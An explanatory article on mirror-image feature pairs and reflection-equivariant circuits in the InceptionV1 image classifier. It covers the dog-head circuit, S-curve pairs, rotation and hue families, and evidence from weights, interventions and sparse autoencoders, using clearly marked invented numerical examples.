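# Mirror-image feature pairs and reflection-equivariant circuits in InceptionV1

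## InceptionV1 and what mirror equivariance means

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. It contains pairs of neurons that detect the same thing facing opposite ways, such as a dog's head turned left and a dog's head turned right, and the weights connecting these neurons are also close to mirror images. This symmetry arose in training and was not built into the network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020), published in the online journal Distill, described the dog-head neurons. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, December 2020) discussed flipped pairs alongside neurons that come in rotated, resized and recoloured versions.

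### Channels and kernels

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. An ensemble of seven copies won that year's ImageNet challenge, a photograph-labelling contest with about 1.2 million training images. The categories include around a hundred breeds of dog, which is why dogs appear so often below. InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 neurons, few enough that a small team could hope to study each one.

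InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each layer holds a stack of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers recording how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the picture. Every position in a channel uses the same weights, so researchers count the whole channel as one neuron, or unit, a convention used here. The network begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine "Inception modules", each of which runs convolutions of several sizes side by side and stacks their outputs. Szegedy and colleagues labelled the modules 3a to 5b, and they appear in the Distill articles as mixed3a to mixed5b. From the first module to the last, the grid shrinks from 28 by 28 positions to 7 by 7, while the number of channels grows from 256 to 1,024.

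A kernel links a channel in one layer to a channel in the next. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe the weights between two layers as a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. The kernel for a given pair of channels is a small two-dimensional grid of numbers, perhaps five by five. Activity in the first channel, up and to the left of the current position, excites the second channel if the number in the grid's upper left corner is positive and inhibits it if the number is negative. The network adds up these contributions from all input channels and then applies a ReLU, which replaces any negative total with zero.

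Many of the units in the Distill articles sit behind a "bottleneck", a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels before the larger convolution runs. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together and draw the product as a single kernel, which skips the ReLU in between. This usually makes the structure easier to read, but Voss and colleagues give boundary detectors as an exception. Contributions from two layers back cancel in the product, although they matter a good deal in the running network. The mirror-image kernels in Distill diagrams are often products of this kind.

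### Finding out what a unit detects

A feature is a property of the image that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to. Researchers mostly use two kinds of picture to find a unit's feature.

They make the first kind, a feature visualization, by optimization. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise, compute how each pixel would have to change to raise the unit's activity, change the image slightly in that direction, and repeat. Without further constraints the result is mostly high-frequency noise, so they also suppress fine-grained patterns, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps. The method is attractive because it gives causal evidence, since whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the unit's activity. Its weakness is that it tends to produce one extreme example.

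Dataset examples, which are real photographs that activate the unit, ideally over a range from weakly to strongly, make up for some of that. For instance, the plain visualization of unit 143 in mixed4a looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert forced the optimization to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and one of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. They concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Another unit, in mixed4e, responds to cats, foxes and cars, and no single description covers it.

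The two kinds of picture are good but incomplete evidence about left and right units. A visualization full of left-facing snouts shows that they activate the unit, but not that right-facing snouts fail to activate it, or that another unit responds equally strongly to right-facing snouts. The direct test is to record both units' responses to a photograph and its mirror image.

### Equivariance under a flip

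The word for the pattern is equivariance: transforming the input changes the activations in a fixed, predictable way. Write x for an image, f(x) for the activations of a layer, and g for a transformation. The layer is equivariant to g if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every image. The symbol g does two jobs here. On the left it acts on pixels, and on the right it acts on activations, where its effect may look quite different. Invariance is the special case in which g does nothing on the right, so that f(g·x) = f(x).

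Let g be a left-right flip of the image. Flipping twice restores the original, so g has order two, and its action on the activations must also undo itself when repeated. This action mirrors positions, because whatever was on the left of the image is now on the right. It also swaps channels, so the unit for a left-facing feature now responds as the unit for the right-facing version did, and vice versa. Two units that swap responses this way form a mirrored pair. A unit whose feature is symmetric, such as a face seen from the front, is its own partner. Its activation map still flips with the image, but its maximum activation across positions stays the same.

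*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) gives a reason why a flip should swap whole neurons rather than blend them in some more complicated way. ReLU acts on each channel separately, and the paper shows that the only invertible linear operations that give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU are permutations of the channels, possibly with each channel multiplied by a positive number. So if every layer of a ReLU network is equivariant to flips, a flip must permute the units, up to such rescaling. The result does not show that the layers of any given network are equivariant.

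The same symmetry constrains the weights. Call the partner of unit a T(a), with T(a) = a for a symmetric unit. The rule is that the kernel from T(a) to T(b) is the left-right mirror image of the kernel from a to b:

K[T(a)→T(b)](dx, dy) = K[a→b](−dx, dy)

where dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical offsets. To see why, suppose that the earlier layer already swaps its pairs correctly. On the flipped image, the activity that unit b used to read on its left in channel a now sits on the right in channel T(a). For T(b) to respond to it exactly as b did, T(b) needs the same weight at the opposite offset. (The two units also need the same bias, the constant that a unit adds before the ReLU.) Bökman and Kahl state the rule for a whole layer at once: permuting the input and output channels must have the same effect on the weights as flipping every kernel.

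As an invented example, suppose an image is a single row of three pixels. A left unit has the kernel (2, 0, −1) and a right unit has the kernel (−1, 0, 2), each followed by a ReLU. For the input (1, 0, 0), the left unit outputs 2 and the right unit outputs 0, because the ReLU turns its −1 into 0. Flipping the input to (0, 0, 1) swaps the responses, so the left unit outputs 0 and the right unit outputs 2.

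In the previous example, the input channel was its own partner. When one mirrored pair feeds another, there are four kernels, and the rule determines two of them from the other two. In another invented example, a left unit in the next layer reads the earlier left unit through (3, 1, 0) and the earlier right unit through (0, 0, −2). Its partner must then read the earlier right unit through (0, 1, 3) and the earlier left unit through (−2, 0, 0). Suppose that across three positions the earlier left unit has activations (2, 0, 0) and the earlier right unit has (0, 0, 1). The new left unit gets 6 − 2 = 4, and the new right unit gets 3 − 4 = −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. After a flip, the earlier units have activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2), and the new units give 0 and 4. An equivariant circuit is a group of features linked by weights that transform along with them in this way.

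The rule holds only approximately in trained networks. Olah and colleagues caution in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* that one member of a family may be wired slightly differently or have a small exception.

### Why convolution does not supply it

Convolutional networks have one equivariance by design. Because a channel applies the same kernel everywhere, shifting the picture shifts the channel's activations by a corresponding amount, apart from effects at the borders and from layers that skip positions. Networks without this constraint have to learn separate copies of an edge detector for different parts of the image.

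Unlike a shift, a flip reverses the order of the pixels inside the window the kernel covers. Sliding the kernel (2, 0, −1) along a strip never turns it into (−1, 0, 2). The architecture doesn't require a kernel to be symmetric, or a second channel to carry its mirror image. Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that standard convolutional networks are equivariant to translations but may not be to other transformations. To address this, they designed networks that also share weights across rotations and reflections. InceptionV1 has no such sharing, so any mirrored kernels in it had to come from training.

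### What researchers knew in 2015

Before anyone had described mirrored pairs in InceptionV1, *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) measured equivariance in AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. Lenc and Vedaldi looked for a single linear map M that turns the features of any image into the features of its transformed version.

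They had reason to expect such maps to be simple. HOG, a hand-designed image description, records the directions of edges in small cells. Flipping an image left to right swaps cells across the picture and swaps mirrored edge directions within each cell, so HOG contains exact mirrored pairs by construction.

For AlexNet, Lenc and Vedaldi had to learn the map. They cut the network after one of its convolutional layers and fed a transformed photograph into the lower part. An inserted layer then moved each activation back to the position it would have had in the untransformed photograph, and a bank of learned linear filters recombined the channels. The upper part of AlexNet classified the result. They trained the filters to keep classification errors low and measured success by the share of validation photographs for which the network's first guess was wrong. On untransformed photographs, that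 share is 43%.

| Learned map inserted after | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Layer 2 | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 44% | 48% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 44% | 51% | 53% |

The maps recover most of the accuracy lost to upside-down flips and rotations, and they work best in the early layers. AlexNet classifies a left-right mirrored photograph nearly as well as the original, so there was almost no lost accuracy to recover for those flips. Lenc and Vedaldi attribute this to the network having learned to be invariant to mirroring.

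To count invariant channels, they then scored each channel by how much the learned map predicted it from itself rather than from other channels. Starting with the highest scores, they replaced the map's entry for each channel with a plain copy of that channel, stopping before classification got more than 5% worse. By this measure, 54% of the channels in the first layer are approximately invariant to left-right flips, as are 51% in the second, 62% in the third, 89% in the fourth, and 255 out of 256 in the fifth. Only 47 channels in the fifth layer are approximately invariant to upside-down flips.

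AlexNet's last convolutional layer could still have left and right units despite the figure of 255, because the criterion is whether classification survives the substitution. Suppose that a layer contains a left-snout unit and a right-snout unit, and that everything downstream simply adds the two. A left-facing dog gives 2 and 0, and its mirror image gives 0 and 2, so the sum is 2 either way. Treating both units as invariant would give the later layers the values in the wrong order without hurting classification, even though each unit responds to only one direction. In fits for upside-down flips, Lenc and Vedaldi found that from the third layer on, the maps that best reproduced the features were not the ones that classified best.

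An invariant output does not imply mirrored pairs either. Bökman and Kahl describe a case in which every image contains an important feature in both orientations. A network could then detect the feature in only one orientation and still give the same answer for every image and its mirror image. In the journal version of their paper, Lenc and Vedaldi (2018) wrote that "little is known of how and where these models achieve invariance" to factors such as horizontal flipping.

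The original InceptionV1 paper also leaves unclear how the network came to handle mirrored photographs. Szegedy and colleagues list several ways they varied the training images: patches covering between 8% and 100% of the picture, changes in aspect ratio, photometric distortions and random choices of resizing method. The list does not include mirroring. They also warn that their sampling methods changed substantially in the months before the contest, which makes it hard to identify one definitive procedure.

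They did use mirrored images in testing. They cut each test photograph into 72 crops, added the mirror image of each, and averaged the network's predictions over all 144. For a single network, this lowered the top-five error, the share of photographs whose correct label is missing from the five best guesses, from 10.07% with one crop to 7.89%. They did not report how much of the gain came from mirroring. Because the 144 crops include every crop's mirror image, the averaged prediction would be the same for a photograph and its flipped copy, whatever units the network contained.

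## The dog-head circuit, March to June 2020

InceptionV1 contains units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show that separate units detect left-facing and right-facing heads over several layers before later units combine their outputs. A simpler way to get the same response could be to detect any patch of the picture that contains eyes, fur and a snout.

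### Two pathways and a union

The circuit spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. Over three of them it consists of two mirrored pathways, one for dogs facing left and one for dogs facing right. Mixed4a, for instance, has units for left-facing heads and right-facing heads, and mixed4b has units for a head with a neck in each direction. Each pathway also inhibits the other at every step, so evidence that a head faces left reduces the activation of units for right-facing heads. This sharpens the contrast between the two.

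The pathways end in pose-invariant dog-head units, which respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The network detects several cases separately, then combines them in a unit that responds to any of them. The same pattern appears in the network's second layer, where some edge detectors respond regardless of which side of the edge is dark, because units for both arrangements excite them.

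In a footnote, Olah and colleagues also mention more direct connections, through which parts of a head influence the later head units without going through the left and right pathways. They don't estimate how much each route contributes, so it is unclear how much of a pose-invariant unit's response depends on the mirrored part of the circuit.

### Where the head has to be

Every connection in the circuit is a kernel, so the weights also depend on where one feature sits relative to another. A dog facing right has its head to the right of its neck, so the right-facing head unit excites the right-facing head-with-neck unit only when the head is on the right. The left-facing units have the same connection with left and right swapped, as the mirrored-kernel rule requires. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this connection to show how a kernel's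 weights, which mean little by themselves, can be understood once one knows what the units at both ends detect.

A pose-invariant unit in the union step is its own mirror partner, so its kernel for right-facing heads should mirror its kernel for left-facing heads. Olah and colleagues found that the excitatory regions extend from the centre in different directions, which lets the snouts converge on one point.

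An invented example shows why this is useful. Suppose that a head unit is active at the middle of the head, and that the snout is one position further along in the direction the dog faces. A pose-invariant unit applies the kernel (0, 1, 2) to input from left-facing heads and (2, 1, 0) to input from right-facing heads. A left-facing head at position 5 has its snout at position 4, and the unit's responses at positions 4, 5 and 6 are 2, 1 and 0. A right-facing head at position 3 also has its snout at position 4, and the responses at positions 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1 and 2. In both cases, the response peaks at the snout. If both kernels were (1, 1, 1), the unit would still respond to both heads, but equally at all three positions, so later layers could not use its output to locate the snout.

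### What the inhibition adds

To see what the inhibition does, ignore position and take one pair of units in each of two layers. Let L1 and R1 be the activations of the earlier left and right units, and let

L2 = ReLU(L1 − R1)

R2 = ReLU(R1 − L1)

U = L2 + R2

where U is the pose-invariant unit. These weights are invented too. If L1 is 3 and R1 is 1, then L2 is 2, R2 is 0 and U is 2. Swapping the inputs gives the same answer, as it should for an invariant unit. If both inputs are 3, they cancel and U is 0. The table compares this with a version in which the inhibition is half as strong, so that L2 = ReLU(L1 − R1/2) and likewise for R2, and with a unit that simply adds L1 and R1.

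| L1, R1 | U with full inhibition | U with half the inhibition | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3, 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

All three units are invariant to swapping left and right, but their outputs in the last row are very different. This is what Olah and colleagues mean when they write that the circuit "has some XOR like properties". XOR, or exclusive or, is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. With full inhibition and inputs of only 0 or 1, U computes XOR exactly. With half the inhibition, two active inputs produce a slightly larger response than one strong input and one weak one. How closely the real circuit resembles XOR therefore depends on the strength of its inhibitory weights and also on their positions, since the responses to two dogs facing opposite ways in different corners of a photograph would not cancel.

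Suppose a patch contains eyes, fur and a snout in no particular arrangement. Some parts are where a left-facing head would have them and others are where a right-facing head would, so L1 and R1 might both be fairly active. The plain sum is highest for this picture, which has no proper head, while full inhibition reduces the response to zero. Olah and colleagues had thought that the network could easily have learned to detect such a jumble, which would also have given it invariant units. They were "somewhat surprised" that gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors, found the version with separate cases.

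If a dog looking straight at the camera activated both sides equally, full cancellation would remove the signal from both. The direct connections might help in that case, since they do not depend on a difference between left and right.

A circuit like this is easy to miss in the weights. Without the two ReLUs in the middle, U would be (L1 − R1) + (R1 − L1), which is zero for every input. Anyone who multiplied the weights across both layers would conclude that L1 has no effect on U. *Visualizing Weights* describes the same kind of cancellation for boundary detectors. This cancellation is a reason to read the dog-head circuit one step at a time.

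### How good the evidence is

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors in mixed3b really detect curves. For one, they rotated photographs until one unit stopped responding and the unit for the next orientation started. For another, they set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand and got units that behaved much like the originals.

The evidence for the dog-head circuit is thinner and consists mostly of feature visualizations, dataset examples and weights. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles, but add that some of their tests take a lot of effort for features this abstract. *Zoom In* does not report how the left and right units respond to flipped photographs, which would be the direct test.

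In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a lecture for a tutorial at the computer vision conference CVPR (2020) on 15 June, Olah asked how one could know that unit 409 in mixed4b detects dog heads, rather than only snouts or a fur texture found only on heads. Photographs of dogs do not separate these possibilities well, because the parts nearly always occur together. The unit's feature visualization shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which counts against both alternatives.

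Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what activates units in InceptionV1. They showed people nine reference images for a unit, then two copies of a photograph with a square covering a different place in each, and asked which copy activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. People were right 68% of the time with feature visualizations, 66% to 67% with alternatives such as real photographs, and 60% with no reference images. So the visualizations helped a little, about as much as photographs did. These scores are averages over units from nine layers and may not hold for the dog-head units.

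Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a second concern in *Don't trust your eyes*. They found that unmodified networks process feature visualizations along largely different paths from natural images, so a visualization may be a poor guide to what a unit does with photographs. By 2023 Olah was comparing the visualizations to variable names in a computer program. He described them as useful as labels and as some causal evidence, but not decisive.

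The weights are better evidence. The kernels put the head on the correct side of the neck, and the left and right versions mirror each other, which would be odd if Olah and colleagues had badly misread the units. But people choose which weights to look at, usually the largest. *Visualizing Weights* warns of a long tail of small weights that are impractical to inspect but could still matter.

In the CVPR lecture, under the question of how researchers know that they are not fooling themselves, Olah reported one intervention, in which removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is the most direct evidence in the case, because it connects a unit labelled from pictures and weights to a specific kind of error. The slides' text gives no figures. It would help to know how many photographs changed class, whether left-facing animals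 were unaffected, and what happened when some other unit from the same layer was removed. If accuracy fell just as much for left-facing animals, the result would show that the unit matters for recognising animals, but not that it specialises in one direction.

We also learn little about the inhibition between the pathways by removing a whole unit, because that removes everything the unit does. A sharper test would delete only the negative weights from one pathway to the other. In the invented example, that would raise the response to (3, 3) from 0 to 6. Olah and colleagues promised a fuller article that would test their theory by editing weights. No such article is among the nine listed in Distill's circuits series, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*, published nine months later, has only a short entry on the circuit, in which Olah and colleagues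 point out that the weights flip between the left and right heads.

### Neurons with several meanings

A more basic objection is that a neuron may respond to several unrelated features. InceptionV1 has many of these polysemantic neurons, and Olah and colleagues consider them a major obstacle to their own programme. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single kernel between them covers 25 possible connections that can't be examined separately.

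A neuron that looks like a dog detector can also carry information about something else. Another circuit in *Zoom In* begins with a car detector in mixed4c, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. They call this superposition, and suggest that it lets the network store more features than it has neurons, with little downside as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Those neurons come after the dog-head circuit in the network. In mid-2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers.

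The intervention is evidence that the head-and-neck unit does something for right-facing animals that the rest of the network could not fully replace, but it does not show that this is all the unit does. If the unit also carried part of a car feature, removing it would cause errors on some cars too, and the finding about right-facing animals would be the same. Ruling this out would require checking the errors across all thousand categories.

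Polysemanticity also makes it harder to recognise a union over cases. A unit that responds to two different things may be combining two versions of one feature, or it may be shared by two unrelated features. Olah and colleagues interpret the pose-invariant dog head as the first kind, which is plausible because both cases are dog heads and later layers can use them in the same way. The distinction is less obvious for simpler units. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) examined a unit in mixed3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder split the unit mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. The leftover shrank as Gorton trained the autoencoder to use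 fewer features at a time, which suggests that the unit represents two separate curve features in superposition.

The same method gives the best available check on whether the left and right cases still appear when researchers no longer treat neurons as the basic unit. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, with dictionaries 16 times the size of the layer and only 32 features active at once. Mixed4b had features for animals facing left and facing right. To trace their connections, Bozoukov removed the activation most closely related to a feature, found the activation in the next layer that changed most, and matched it to the most similar feature there. The left and right features both led to a single feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which led to features for dogs with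 fluffy white fur and for dogs' legs.

This makes it less likely that left and right detectors are an accident of looking at individual neurons. It is still an example and does not measure how common the pattern is. Bozoukov also identified the features from visualizations and photographs, much as Olah and colleagues had done. The match with the dog-head circuit is loose, since Bozoukov describes the mixed4c feature in one place as detecting animal faces and in another as detecting animals near the bottom of the image. Bozoukov followed the largest effect from each feature to the next layer, and so did not test whether the left and right features inhibit each other.

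## Mirrored pairs beside rotation, scale and hue families, December 2020

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance* presents the left and right dog heads as one example of a wider pattern in which InceptionV1 contains several transformed copies of the same feature. Olah and colleagues also describe mirrored pairs of dog snout detectors, S-curve detectors, and units that respond to a human beside an animal. They found the pairs by inspection and show weights only for the human-beside-animal units. They do not report how any of these units respond to flipped photographs.

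The article reports that rotated copies are especially common in the early layers but less prominent in the middle layers, where flipped pairs become "quite prevalent". A likely reason is that photographs contain edges and curves at every angle, whereas dogs and people are nearly always upright but may face either way. The article gives no counts for any layer.

In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) tested the rotation half of this claim in other networks, but did not measure flips. They rotated 2,000 ImageNet photographs by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. For each channel, they searched the same layer for the channel whose activation map, once rotated, best matched the first channel's response to the rotated photograph. They also scored how well the first channel's own rotated map matched that response. If the best match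 is much better than the self-match, the channel probably has a rotated copy. The gap between the two scores was larger in the early layers than in the late ones in all six networks they tested, including Inception-V3, a later relative of InceptionV1.

*SEIS* (2026) reports a similar trend in a ResNet-18 trained on small pictures in 100 categories. The network's equivariance score starts at about 0.95 in the early layers and falls with depth, while its invariance score rises from about 0.11 to 0.34. The scores measure how whole layers respond to small rotations, shifts and rescalings, so they do not show how many units have rotated copies.

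### Why S-curves come in pairs

S-curves need mirrored pairs, unlike plain arcs, for a geometric reason that Olah and colleagues do not give.

An arc's mirror image is also a rotated copy of the arc. Both bend left when followed from one end and right when followed from the other. If an arc bulges towards a direction θ, measured anticlockwise from the right, its left-right mirror image bulges towards 180° − θ. An arc at 30° therefore becomes an arc at 150°, which a rotation by 120° would also produce.

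An S bends left and then right when traced from either end, while its mirror image bends right and then left. Rotation never changes a left bend into a right bend, so no rotation in the plane turns an S into its mirror image.

Suppose a network has ten arc detectors, spaced 36 degrees apart and starting with an arc that bulges to the right. These include five mirrored pairs (0° with 180°, 36° with 144°, and so on), so the network needs no extra units to cover flipped arcs. Ten rotated copies of an S-curve detector would cover only one kind of S, so the network would need a second set for the reversed kind. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues list S-curve units among those that use curves as parts, and do not count them as curve detectors.

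A dog's snout in profile is like an S in this respect. Rotating a left-facing snout by 180 degrees makes it point right but also turns it upside down.

The apparent increase in flipped pairs from early to middle layers may come partly from differences in the features' symmetry. Edges, lines and arcs all have an axis of symmetry, so their mirror images are also rotated copies, and the article classifies these families under rotation. In the middle layers, more features have mirror images that a rotation cannot produce.

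### A human beside an animal

One of the human-beside-animal units responds to a human on the left and an animal on the right, and its partner responds to the reverse. Olah and colleagues trace both to the same inputs. Human detectors excite each unit on the side where it responds to a human and inhibit it on the other side. Other units, mainly dog detectors, do the opposite.

With invented weights on a strip of three positions, the human-left unit could read the human channel through the kernel (1, 0, −1) and the dog channel through (−1, 0, 1). Its partner reads the human channel through (−1, 0, 1) and the dog channel through (1, 0, −1). After a ReLU, the two units give these responses:

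| Picture | Human-left unit | Human-right unit |
|---|---|---|
| Human left, dog right | 2 | 0 |
| Dog left, human right | 0 | 2 |
| Human left, nothing right | 1 | 0 |
| Humans on both sides | 0 | 0 |
| Human and dog both on the left | 0 | 0 |

The negative weights make the units sensitive to the arrangement. Without them, the human-left unit would give 1 for two humans, or for a human and a dog on the same side. Even with them, a lone human on the left produces half the full response, which a bias of −1 would remove.

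In this idealized version, flipping both kernels turns the human-left unit into its partner, and so does exchanging the human and dog channels without flipping the kernels. The results are the same because the dog kernel is the mirror image of the human kernel, which the mirrored-kernel rule does not require. If the human kernel were (2, 0, −1) and the dog kernel stayed at (−1, 0, 1), flipping would give (−1, 0, 2) for humans and (1, 0, −1) for dogs, while exchanging the channels would give (−1, 0, 1) for humans and (2, 0, −1) for dogs. Only the flipped unit would then be an exact mirrored partner. In InceptionV1 the match can only be approximate, since the animal side also takes input from units other than dog detectors.

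Olah and colleagues describe a similar coincidence among colour contrast units in the early layers. Each of these detects one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so the family varies in both hue and orientation. Take a unit that detects red on the left and cyan on the right. Shifting every hue halfway round the colour wheel gives cyan on the left and red on the right, and so does rotating the unit by 180 degrees. In their notation,

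(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°)

A grid of six hues and eight orientations would therefore contain 24 different units, not 48, because each appears twice.

A program can shift every hue in a photograph by a fixed amount, but no comparably simple operation on pixels replaces every human with a dog and vice versa. Olah and colleagues still list human and dog versions of the same feature in a miscellaneous group, along with dog heads with short and long snouts, and units for different camera perspectives in a network trained on photographs of places. They acknowledge that people might not think of these as equivariance in the classical sense, but consider them essentially the same phenomenon.

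### Rotation, scale and hue

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b form a longer cycle than a mirrored pair. Olah and colleagues treat them as ten rotations, so turning the picture by a tenth of a full circle moves each detector's response to the next detector, and ten such turns return it to where it started. A line looks the same after only half a turn, and the hatch texture detectors repeat after a quarter turn.

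The evidence for this family is much stronger than for the mirrored pairs. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) supplemented their test on rotated photographs with drawings of artificial curves that varied in orientation and radius. Some of these drawings raised a detector's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. A similar test of a mirrored pair would be simpler, because each photograph has only one mirror image.

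Scaled copies of a feature usually sit in different layers. InceptionV1 detects small circles in its early layers and large circles in later ones, and it builds both from curve detectors of the corresponding size, using the same general pattern of weights. Enlarging a circle therefore shifts the response to a later layer, whereas flipping a snout shifts it to another unit in the same layer. Repeated enlargement never returns a circle to its starting size, so scaling does not form a cycle as rotations and flips do.

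Hue does form a cycle. Colour center-surround units detect one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it, with the hues varying between units. Olah and colleagues found such units as deep as the seventh or eighth layer. In one circuit between two sets of them, the earlier unit for a given hue excites the later unit for the same hue, units for slightly different hues inhibit it, and units for very different hues have weights close to zero. As with left and right dog heads, the inhibition sharpens the distinction between similar features, but here it depends on distance around the colour wheel.

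### Three kinds of circuit

The weights follow a similar rule in all these families. If a and b are units at particular positions, and T is a transformation that moves the positions and exchanges the units, Olah and colleagues write the rule as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

The mirrored-kernel rule is the case where the transformation T is a flip. "Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks" sorts circuits by whether the transformation changes the input features, the output features or both.

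In an invariant-to-equivariant circuit, the inputs stay the same and the outputs change. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) analyse an example in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. Fifteen units in mixed3a detect boundaries between fine texture and coarse or blurred texture, each at a different angle. Such boundaries often occur where an object in focus meets a blurred background. The units' strongest inputs fall into the same two groups, one for fine texture and one for coarse texture. In a detector for fine texture on the left, the fine-texture group excites the unit on the left and inhibits it on the right, while the coarse-texture group does the reverse. Rotating this arrangement gives the other detectors.

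This explanation requires the inputs to be roughly invariant. To test this, Schubert and colleagues used a matrix factorization to combine each group of inputs into a single signal, then measured its response to artificial textures. Both signals depended on how fine the texture was and varied little with its angle. One input unit was a partial exception because it already detects a contrast between textures. Its weights to one of the detectors suggest that it mostly serves there as another fine-texture input.

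The human-beside-animal circuit is the mirror version of this type. Its inputs are human and dog detectors, which Olah and colleagues treat as invariant to flips, and its outputs are a mirrored pair. They do not report a test of these inputs like the one for textures. If the dog detectors preferred dogs facing left, for example, the two output units would not swap responses exactly when the image is flipped, even if the weights were perfectly mirrored.

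In Olah and colleagues' example of an equivariant-to-invariant circuit, green-purple colour contrast units at several angles feed a unit that detects green surrounded by purple. At the left edge of a green spot, purple is on the left and green is on the right, and at the right edge the order is reversed. The center-surround unit therefore needs excitation from a different contrast unit in each direction. The weights form the same rotating pattern as in the texture circuit, with the inputs and outputs exchanged. The last step of the dog-head circuit is also equivariant-to-invariant, because it combines left and right heads in a unit that responds to both.

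In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, the input and output features both change under the transformation. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four curve detectors, 90 degrees apart, in each of two layers. Along the line of the curve, each later detector is excited by the earlier detector with the same orientation and inhibited by the one with the opposite orientation. Rotating the later detector by 90 degrees means taking input from a different earlier detector and rotating the kernel.

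This inhibition may explain another observation in *Curve Detectors*. Cammarata and colleagues found that curve detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which they call echoes, while those in mixed3b do not. Suppose that an earlier detector responds with 1 to its preferred curve and 0.2 to the opposite one. When a later detector's opposite curve appears, it gets 0.2 from the earlier detector with its own orientation and −1 from the opposite detector. The total is negative, so the ReLU removes the echo. (The numbers are invented.)

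The earlier steps of the dog-head circuit have the same form, since the inputs and outputs there both come in left and right versions.

A circuit can also belong to different types for different transformations. Vertical colour contrasts of every hue excite vertical line detectors and inhibit horizontal ones, while horizontal contrasts do the reverse. Rotation changes both the contrast units and the line detectors, but a shift in hue changes only the contrast units.

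### Missing members and searches by hand

Olah and colleagues warn that some families are missing transformed copies. Cammarata and colleagues found that even the curve detectors are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations they cover. Units that respond to two different curves help fill these gaps. Gorton later found sparse autoencoder features for several of the missing orientations, including some with no corresponding neuron. At least some of the gaps therefore come from treating single neurons as the features.

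A missing member is harder to notice in a mirrored pair than in a larger family. Nine curve detectors with a gap in their orientations still look like a family, and the gap shows where to search, but a left-snout unit without a partner looks like any other single unit. Researchers who search by eye will therefore tend to find complete pairs, and cannot easily tell what fraction of direction-specific features have a partner. The members of a family may also be inexact copies. Some of the circuits in the article are unusually tidy because Olah and colleagues chose the hue and curve units to make the weights easy to follow.

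They describe the search as considerable work, which involved poring through neurons. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated part of it for mixed3b with a group crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features from several versions of each picture together. Gorton used 16 rotations, each with and without a flip, and recorded the activations at the corresponding point in all 32 versions. The crosscoder had to predict the activations for every version from those for the original picture alone.

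Each learned feature then consists of 32 blocks of activations, one for each version. Rotating or flipping a feature only rearranges its blocks, so a program can compare two features under all 32 rearrangements and keep the best match. The resulting clusters largely agree with the families that researchers had found by hand. The blocks of a curve feature matched their original arrangement again only after a full turn, while those of a line feature did so after half a turn.

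The method could also test the argument about S-curves. A flipped block of an arc feature should match one of its rotated blocks, while a flipped block of an S-curve feature should match none. Gorton examines three features this way, ranging from curved to nearly straight, but does not count flipped pairs.

### A network with rotation built in

Olah and colleagues also trained a network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, with rotational symmetry built in. They forced half of its units to have 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. They made no effort to tune it and described its accuracy on ImageNet as "abysmal". Still, its mixed3b layer contained counterparts of several rotated families in InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries, small protrusions and the direction in which fur parts.

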